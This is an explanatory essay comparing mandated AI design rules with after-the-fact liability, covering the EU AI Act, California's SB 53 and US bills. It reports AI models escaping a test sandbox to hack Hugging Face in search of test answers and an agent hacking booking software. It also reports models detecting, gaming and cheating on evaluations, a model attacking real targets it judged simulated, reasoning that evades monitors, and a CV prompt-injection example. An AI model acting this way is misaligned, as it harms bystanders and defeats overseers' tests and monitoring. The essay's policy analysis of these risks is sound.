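# Regulating AI by mandated technical design or by liability after harm

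## Rules before the harm and liability after it

Governments have two main ways to make AI developers take care. They can set rules that apply before any harm occurs, called ex ante rules, which require a system to have certain features or capabilities, such as controls, activity logs or a means of shutting it down. Or they can leave the design to the developer and make the developer pay if the system harms someone, which is called ex post liability. Cars, oil tankers and medical implants have long been subject to both. Legislators in Europe and the United States are still deciding how to combine them for AI.

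### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into another company's systems. The test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had therefore relaxed their usual refusals and confined them to an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The models escaped to the open internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody appears to have told them to attack anyone.

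Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Its co-founder Clement Delangue, quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so sophisticated. The disclosed damage was small. Scientific American listed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models.

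On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to maintain a way to shut down their models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach, but it did not prompt the bill. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly, as Virtualization & Cloud Review reported in *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*.

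The other response came on 1 October, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on AI agents, which are software that carries out tasks on its own. The bill would make the agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). At a Senate hearing the day before, Hawley had argued that agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Democrats at the same hearing concentrated on mandatory safety standards and reviews, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Each bill has a sponsor from each party, so the disagreement is not a party divide.

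### Four questions that separate a rule from liability

The two approaches differ in who decides how much care is enough, when they decide it, what information they have, and who receives any fine or award.

Under an ex ante rule, a legislature or agency sets requirements once for every firm the rule covers. A technical mandate, such as the shutdown bill, is an ex ante rule about what a system must contain, must be able to do, or must be unable to do. Under ex post liability, a judge or jury decides a case about one defendant and one injury. If the claim is for negligence (liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care), the court has to work out what reasonable care would have been. Under strict liability the court does not have to do this, because the defendant must pay for the harm it caused however careful it was. The firm then decides for itself how much to spend on precautions,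 knowing that it will pay for any harm they fail to prevent.

A rule binds from the day it takes effect, while a court can act only once somebody has suffered harm and sued. Several years or even decades may pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment, and the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before judgment, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024). But a firm that expects to pay later has a reason to take care now, so the labels "ex ante" for rules and "ex post" for liability are a little misleading. For this reason *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, treats tort law (the body of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation) as partly preventive. The primer adds that some harms, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a deepfake in the last days of an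 election, move too fast for a later remedy to be of much use.

The difference in information is probably the most important of the four for a technology that changes this quickly. Whoever writes a rule has to predict the harm, and a wrong prediction can burden harmless uses or miss the harm that occurs. The Hugging Face breach is a good example of a miss. California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the laws' shared definition required OpenAI to report this one. The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, but only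 if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the first two of these conditions arguable and the last hard to satisfy, and concluded that the laws arguably did not apply.

A court can decide a negligence claim even if legislators did not foresee the episode. It can examine what went wrong and whether the developer took reasonable care with this particular model and test environment. The plaintiff can also demand documents from the defendant, which matters here because in July outsiders still knew very little about how well OpenAI had secured the environment. But the court learns all this only after the harm, and about a single event. It also has to guard against hindsight, since almost any precaution looks obvious once its absence has done damage.

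A fine for breaking a rule goes to the government, which can impose it even if nobody was hurt. Under the shutdown bill, penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to a report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Damages go to the injured party, and they require an injury and someone willing to sue over it. Delangue said that Hugging Face would not take legal action for the time being and that US law needed amending, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* Even if Hugging Face sued and won, OpenAI might owe little in ordinary damages for an event that OpenAI itself called unprecedented, because the loss was modest and compensation does not account for harm that nearly occurred.

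Rules and liability also differ in who pays first. *Mapping AI Policy* observes that developers bear the initial cost of complying with a rule and usually pass it on to consumers, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss until a slow, expensive and uncertain process compensates them. A technology company can afford that process, but someone with a small loss and no lawyer often can't, and a harm spread thinly over many such people may never reach court.

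Fines and criminal penalties for breaking an ex ante rule are part of enforcing that rule, though they are easily confused with liability because they too come after something has gone wrong. A firm fined for lacking a required control owes the fine whether or not the missing control hurt anybody. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore distinguish three sources of pressure on a developer: the requirement itself, the penalty for ignoring it, and damages if harm follows.

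### Models, agents and the people around them

Under either approach, which firm owes a duty depends on how an AI system gets from the laboratory to the person it harms. Following that path requires a few technical terms.

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from training on large amounts of data rather than from steps written by a programmer. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Legislators use it as a rough measure of capability, often together with cost or revenue, when they want a law to reach only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The draft shutdown bill combines financial and computing thresholds in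 this way.

An agent is a model that can browse websites, run code, send messages or use accounts, and that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Hacking has become a liability problem for AI companies because an agent can do damage by itself, whereas a chatbot that only produces text usually does damage only when a person acts on its output.

Many developers keep the weights of their best models private and control the computers that run them. If a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", other people can keep copies that the developer cannot recall. A legal duty to be able to switch a model off can therefore accomplish a good deal when the weights are private, but much less once they are published. *Mapping AI Policy* describes open weights as a trade-off, since they may keep power over AI from concentrating in a few firms while making it harder to restrain malicious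 users and enforce rules.

Four parties recur in the law: the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who puts it to use in a product or service; the user, who gives it a task; and the bystander, who is anyone else the system harms. The July incident is an unusually simple case because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, having built the models, run them and set the test, and Hugging Face was the bystander.

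In most cases, it will be harder to tell who is responsible. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and took another customer's spot. The user presumably did not want a break-in. If one firm built the agent on another firm's model and ran it on a third firm's cloud service, each could blame the others. If the model was open-weight, its developer might not know the product exists. Any workable law has to specify which of them must take precautions, or which must pay for the harm.

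A deployer can bargain with a developer over safety, and a user can stop using the product, but a bystander, such as the person who lost a place in the class, has no dealings with any of them. Contract law gives bystanders little protection, but tort law gives them more because the duty to take reasonable care extends to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract.

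### What already applies, and what a legislature has to add

That duty already exists in the American states and other common-law systems. It covers risky activities by default, so it can apply to an AI developer without legislation that mentions AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues made this point two years before the breach, using a hypothetical that is still relevant. In it, researchers assessing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law for failing to take proper precautions.

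A lawsuit is testing something close to that argument. On 29 September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court over the Hugging Face attack. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's claim that OpenAI broke California law by failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were running amok without proper safeguards. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the group argued, as quoted in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group relied on existing law and did not have to wait for Congress.

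Existing law may still be a poor fit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil claims, but that hacking statutes may require proof of intent, a test written for human offenders. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

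A technical mandate, by contrast, binds nobody until a legislature or an authorized agency adopts it, and the details may take longer. A House bill from September 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for the secure use of AI agents, including tamper-proof logs of what they do. The agency would have a year after enactment to produce them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

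A legislature that does nothing has in effect chosen liability law as the courts have left it. If it acts, it can add preventive rules to liability, replace liability with such rules, or change liability law itself.

The shutdown bill tries to add regulation to liability, which leaves injured people free to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, unless the legislature has said otherwise. They favour combining the two, but if forced to pick one for frontier AI they would probably choose regulation, with tort law filling the gap until regulation is in place and supporting it afterwards.

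Under replacement, a firm that meets the stated requirements gains protection from lawsuits. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a version in which companies receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. A firm with less to fear from lawsuits can be more open about its practices, but people harmed by a compliant firm bear the loss themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that legislatures are entitled to make this bargain but advise them to be careful about it.

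The third course leaves the technology to the developer and changes who can sue, over what, or what they must prove. Besides the Hawley–Murphy bill, Congress has before it Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Another bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let the federal Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties bring claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers. Judges can also change liability rules without a statute. Ramakrishnan, in a *Yale Journal on Regulation* article, urges them to widen the duty of care for cases in which a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would.

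The European Union is adding rules for AI and changing its liability law at the same time. Its AI Act sets requirements that regulators can enforce with fines, and a separate directive, due to take effect in December 2026, will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

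## What a safety mandate can prescribe: design, performance or process

A legislature writing a safety rule for AI can require a part the product must have, a result the product must achieve, or a procedure the firm must follow. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, match these options to the acting, output and planning stages of a firm's work. A design standard, which they call technology-based, tells the firm what equipment to use or what steps to take. A performance standard sets a result and leaves the means to the firm. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own risks and write a plan for controlling them, and often to carry out the plan.

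Which kind of mandate will work depends mostly on what the regulator can find out. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a design standard is viable when firms resemble one another and their technology is stable, because one prescription can suit them all for some time. A performance standard is viable when the regulator can measure the result cheaply. The case for a management-based rule is strongest when the result is hard to measure and either the firms differ or their technology keeps changing.

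### Design standards

Since the 1986 model year, US federal rules have required new cars to carry a third brake light, high in the centre of the rear. Before writing such a rule, the regulator has to know that the feature will prevent enough collisions to justify its cost. Compliance is easy to check, since an inspector can look at the car and press the brake pedal.

Design standards become outdated when technology changes. A carmaker that invented a better warning would still have to fit the brake light, and Coglianese and Lazer warn that requiring a particular technology can remove a firm's reason to look for a cheaper or better one. This matters little for brake lights, which change slowly, but more for a law such as California's AI Transparency Act. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the act as requiring developers of generative AI to enable digital watermarking, which marks content as AI-made.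 Developers would still have to do so even if someone invented a more reliable way to identify such content.

### Performance standards

The federal standard for frontal crashes prescribes performance. When a car carrying instrumented dummies hits a rigid barrier, the forces on the dummies must stay below set limits. For some years manufacturers could meet the standard with either airbags or automatic seat belts. The regulator needed to know which crash to stage, what forces injure people and how to measure them, but not which of the two restraints was better.

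A performance standard can outlast several generations of technology because it does not specify which technology to use. It becomes inadequate if the test no longer resembles the danger, or never covered all of it. For instance, a crash test with a dummy the size of an average man is a poorer measure of how well the car protects a small woman. An AI performance standard might require a model to refuse nearly all of a set of requests for help in making a weapon. The regulator could leave the training method to the developer, but would have to choose requests that represent what dangerous users will ask.

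### Management-based rules

American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to identify the points where contamination could occur, set a limit at each, monitor it and record what they did when a reading exceeded the limit. The processors chose the limits and methods themselves. Coglianese and Lazer use this as one of their main examples of a management-based rule.

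The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does something similar for AI. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and defines a frontier model by training compute. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's capabilities could be dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is complying.

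The statute does not specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which precautions are good enough, so the state needed relatively little technical knowledge to write it. Officials can easily check that a framework exists and covers the ten topics, but it is harder to find out whether the developer followed it. The version of the bill before a California State Assembly committee in July 2025 included outside audits of whether firms followed their own protocols. The enacted text only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. The California Legislature also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is not much for a company with revenue above $500 million.

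SB 53 is still stricter than some rules of this type. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that requires firms to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but not to follow the plans or make them public. Federal meat inspectors, however, can test samples for contamination, and SB 53 has no comparable check on whether a framework has made a model safe.

A management-based rule should stay useful longest of the three approaches, because a firm can revise its plan without waiting for the legislature. But the firm can also weaken the plan the same way, and if its main legal risk is breaking a published promise, a careful lawyer will advise it to promise little. Because the firm must publish and justify changes, outsiders have some chance of noticing when it weakens the plan, but they cannot reject the change.

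SB 53's planning duty can cover problems that a narrow list of prohibited events would miss. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face arguably fell outside the state's definition of a reportable incident, but the planning duty covers internal use of models and mentions models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI therefore had to have an approach to that problem before the breach. The duty applies only to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

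### Requirements that are hard to classify

Suppose a law requires a developer to be able to stop inference, the running of a model. This is closer to a performance standard for a control than to a design standard, because the developer could comply by cutting the power, revoking access or halting the software. A maximum stopping distance is a similar standard for brakes. A regulator could check compliance with a drill, especially if the law set a time limit, but the drill would not show how much damage the model could do before it stopped. If the goal is to reduce harm, the rule still resembles a design standard in that lawmakers have chosen one means of doing so in advance.

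A requirement for "appropriate human oversight", an idea that also recurs in the EU AI Act, specifies neither a design feature nor a measurable result. An employee who approves four hundred AI decisions an hour formally oversees them but has little time to examine each one. Until a regulator or standards body explains what counts as appropriate, each firm has to decide for itself and be ready to defend its decision. The requirement then works like a management-based rule that gives few instructions for the plan. If nobody examines the firm's decision until after an accident, the court will ask nearly the same question as in a negligence case, which removes much of the reason for having a rule beforehand.

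"Keep logs for six months" is the easiest of these to classify. It prescribes a step, so it is a design standard, and an inspector can test it by asking for a record from five months ago. But keeping a log does not itself prevent harm. A log is useful for what investigators, injured people or the firm's own managers can learn from it, and that can diminish even if the firm complies fully. Developers often monitor agents by reading the text in which the agents plan their actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems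 that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A developer could therefore keep an agent's complete log and still have a poor record of why it acted.

### The case for performance standards

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, in *Performance-Based Regulation*, summarise a workshop at which officials from a dozen government agencies discussed the advantages and disadvantages of setting results rather than means. The argument in favour has four premises:

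1. The public cares about the result, such as fewer injuries, more than about how a firm achieves it.
2. Firms know more than regulators about how to achieve it.
3. Firms that can choose their own methods will find cheaper or better ones.
4. The regulator can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost.

If all of these are true, the regulator should set the required result, test for it and otherwise leave firms alone. The premises about firms' knowledge and inventiveness seem especially strong for AI. A legislator in 2022 would have struggled to name the right controls for the agents of 2026. The premise about what the public wants is mostly sound too, but it needs some qualification because, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, a uniform target can cost one firm far more than another.

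Performance standards are weakest in assuming that regulators can measure results. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that critical results are often difficult or prohibitively expensive to assess. People want a frontier model to do no serious harm in use, but a regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe to measure that. It has to test the model before release and treat behaviour in the test as a guide to behaviour afterwards.

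A crash test can predict how a car will perform on the road because a steel door bends the same way there as in a laboratory. Emissions tests gave misleading results for Volkswagen diesel cars fitted with software that, as the company admitted in 2015, recognised the official test and ran the full pollution controls only then. People designed that software to deceive the regulator, but a language model may learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone at the developer intending it.

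### Models that recognise tests

In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reported. A regulator could not assume that this model took the test scenario at face value. But the figure covers one model in one test, and the model may have considered the possibility without concluding that it was being tested. The figure was also reported without a matching one for ordinary use. If the model raises the question just as often during real work, raising it does not help the model tell a test from real work. The figure also does not show whether the model behaved any differently as a result.

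Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tried to fill these gaps with *EvalDetectBench*. They assembled 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to judge which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. Models can therefore often detect a test when asked, but the benchmark does not cover whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

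The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models do better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring made a large difference, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. Models that underperform in tests are less alarming than models that hide bad behaviour, but the tests would still give a regulator an inaccurate measure of how models behave in real use.

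A newer model may react more strongly to signs that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task telling the model that the environment measured agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, whereas its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 also found an increase between models. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse. A regulator cannot correct the test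 results without knowing both.

A failed test is still valuable evidence. During another AISI test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that in re-creations of the incident the model frequently decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. This supports a regulator's decision to hold back a model that has failed a test much more than a decision to clear one because it has passed.

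Making a pass compulsory could also make the test less informative. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, used to reduce covert misbehaviour. Observed misbehaviour fell, but the models' awareness of their situation rose, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test. A developer that trains a model until it passes could cause the same problem unintentionally. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A law that required a passing result would have to provide for cases in which the evaluator issues no assessment.

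Better tests would help, and OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes testing a new model on replayed conversations from real use, with identifying details removed. This is partly to make the test harder to distinguish from deployment. A regulator would need the developer's records to do this, and past conversations may contain few examples of the rare situations that could lead to a catastrophe.

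Performance standards remain more promising for the controls around a model than for the model's own conduct. A regulator can time a shutdown or hire people to try to break out of a test environment, and neither measurement depends on the model behaving naturally. For the model's conduct, Coglianese and Lazer's analysis suggests management-based rules, since the result is hard to measure and the technology keeps changing. SB 53 still has the measurement problem, because its frameworks must explain how developers assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and developers do much of that assessment with tests. The law in effect leaves the problem to the developer, which can at least examine the model's internals and change a test that isn't working without waiting for the legislature.

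## Required controls and logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines design, performance and management-based rules. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a listed use.

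Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that scores job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the Act, the company (the "provider") has most of the duties, and the employer (the "deployer") has fewer.

### What a hiring tool must contain

Article 9 is a management-based rule. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the vendor must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, adopt measures against them, and revise this work as evidence comes in from tools already sold. It must try to remove a risk by design before relying on other controls or warnings to the employer. An obvious risk is that the tool marks down applicants with employment gaps, which would disadvantage women who have taken time off to have children. The vendor would have to test for this before sale, using metrics and thresholds it had set in advance.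 This duty mostly produces a file and a set of test results. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who decides this, and in practice it is usually the vendor.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the tool complies. This documentation covers the tool's design, training data, test results and oversight arrangements, and the vendor must keep it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

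A hiring tool must record events automatically throughout its life, so logging has to be built into the software. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, the records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the vendor and the employer monitor the tool. The article doesn't list the events a hiring tool must record, as it does for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system checked, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

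The hiring vendor has to decide for itself what to log. The appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that helps companies comply with the Act, suggests recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes. An investigator could learn from such a log that the tool ranked an applicant 212th and that the recruiter did not change the ranking. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the employer. That minimum may be too short for a rejected applicant who learns only later that software did the ranking.

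The vendor must also build in human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. For the hiring tool, this could mean three features that an inspector could test in an afternoon: a screen showing what each score is based on, a way to move applicants up or down, and a switch that turns off the ranking and leaves applications in order of arrival.

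The stop switch is probably the least useful of these controls. A hiring tool is likely to cause harm gradually, through hundreds of rankings that each look plausible, and a recruiter who sees nothing wrong has no reason to use the switch. The Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent requirement for recruitment.

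Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The vendor must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for the tool. A checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, asks for documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions. The tool also needs protection against manipulation, for instance by an applicant who adds hidden white text to a CV instructing the model to rank it first.

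Accuracy is harder to define for this hiring tool. A hospital can check an AI reading of a scan against a biopsy, but an employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done the job. If the vendor measures accuracy by agreement with past hiring decisions, a tool that reproduces past prejudice will score well. Article 15 therefore sets a performance standard but largely lets the firm choose what to measure and what result is good enough.

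### Assessment and fines

Under Article 43, the vendor can assess the hiring tool itself and put it on sale without an outside inspector's approval. The vendor signs a declaration that the tool conforms and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign of product compliance. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, known as a notified body. AI in a regulated product follows that product's existing assessment procedure, which may involve a notified body. National authorities can later demand the hiring vendor's documentation and order the tool off the market.

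Article 99 caps fines for breaches of the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for banned practices is €35 million or 7%. The cap for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the two amounts, so a small vendor of hiring software with €20 million in turnover could owe at most €600,000 for a breach of the logging or oversight rules.

### How standards turn the wording into engineering

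Engineers need more detail than a phrase like "an appropriate level" gives them. The Act leaves most of that detail to harmonised standards, technical specifications that the Commission requests from European standards organisations. For AI, these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. A logging standard could specify which events to record, what each record contains and how to protect it from alteration.

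Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the European Commission checks that it accurately reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A system that meets the cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The presumption does not prevent claims for compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive. A vendor may demonstrate compliance without following the standard, but a small firm would rarely find this worthwhile.

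The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a faster procedure, which they described as exceptional and temporary. It lets them publish a draft without a formal vote if the draft gets a positive result at the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties comment.

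The first standard under the request came out in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline. It covers quality management, or how a company organises its compliance work, so it does little to settle what a hiring tool must log or how accurate it must be. Publication alone also does not create the presumption. In June 2026, the standard's catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still marked it "Not Harmonized".

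The drafts that matter more to engineers are less advanced. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) went out for enquiry only in May 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management and trustworthiness standards as still in development, although the committee has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

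### The new timetable

The high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. Its preamble gives the late standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. These dates now apply:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
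| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, and the Commission's power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for listed uses, including recruitment |
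| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply once it found that standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in case they were not ready in time. The adopted text sets only fixed dates. A vendor of AI hiring tools will therefore have to comply from December 2027 even if the logging standard is delayed again.

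The delay shows what can happen when a legislature enacts a general duty and relies on others to supply the detail. Three years after the Commission requested the standards, the EU had to choose between enforcing requirements that many firms did not know how to meet and postponing them. The EU relied on the standards bodies partly by choice, because Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if those bodies fail to deliver. But the Commission would have needed much of the same technical expertise, and according to the Omnibus preamble, common specifications were late too.

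The postponement also affects systems sold after the new date. A vendor that lawfully puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027 can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. The main exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Most software changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but it still gives the vendor a reason to sell early and to delay a major redesign, including one that would make the tool safer.

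The Omnibus made some rules wait for standards, but not its new ban on certain image generators. The ban covers generators intended to produce the prohibited material and those that can foreseeably and reproducibly do so without significant modification, unless the latter have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble suggests filtering training data, training models to refuse, and screening outputs, but leaves the choice to the developer. Leaving the choice open allowed the ban to apply less than five months after the Omnibus was signed. It also leaves developers unsure exactly how much protection is enough, much as negligence law would.

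### General-purpose models

If the hiring vendor builds its tool on another company's general-purpose model, that company has separate duties. Every developer of such a model must provide documentation, and Article 55 adds requirements for models with "systemic risk", a category the Act defines partly by training compute. These developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
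- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The article does not require a particular control such as a stop button. It is closer to California's SB 53 than to the hiring tool's requirements.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, contains the detail. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk, defines levels of risk in advance, and decides before release whether the model's risks are acceptable. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation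 of people. It then reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Unlike SB 53, the Code generally calls for independent evaluation, with exceptions.

The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents to report, normally within five days. This comes closer than the American definitions to covering an event like the July breach at Hugging Face, though it is less clear how far the duty extends to a model still in internal testing.

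According to the European Parliament's timeline, only harmonised standards can create a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. Signing the Code does not create that presumption, but signatories can still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Other developers must use adequate alternative means to show that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

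The hiring vendor may be unable to test or document its tool properly without information from the model's developer. Article 25 requires the two to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the developer will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

### Objections

The most common complaint is about cost. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems to the Commission. A Korean news article, 송 (2026), *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, puts the cost at €29,300 per system per year. Both figures are second-hand and only the second is clearly annual, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude. Costs of this size could matter a lot to a start-up with three customers, though a vendor with five hundred would barely notice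 them.

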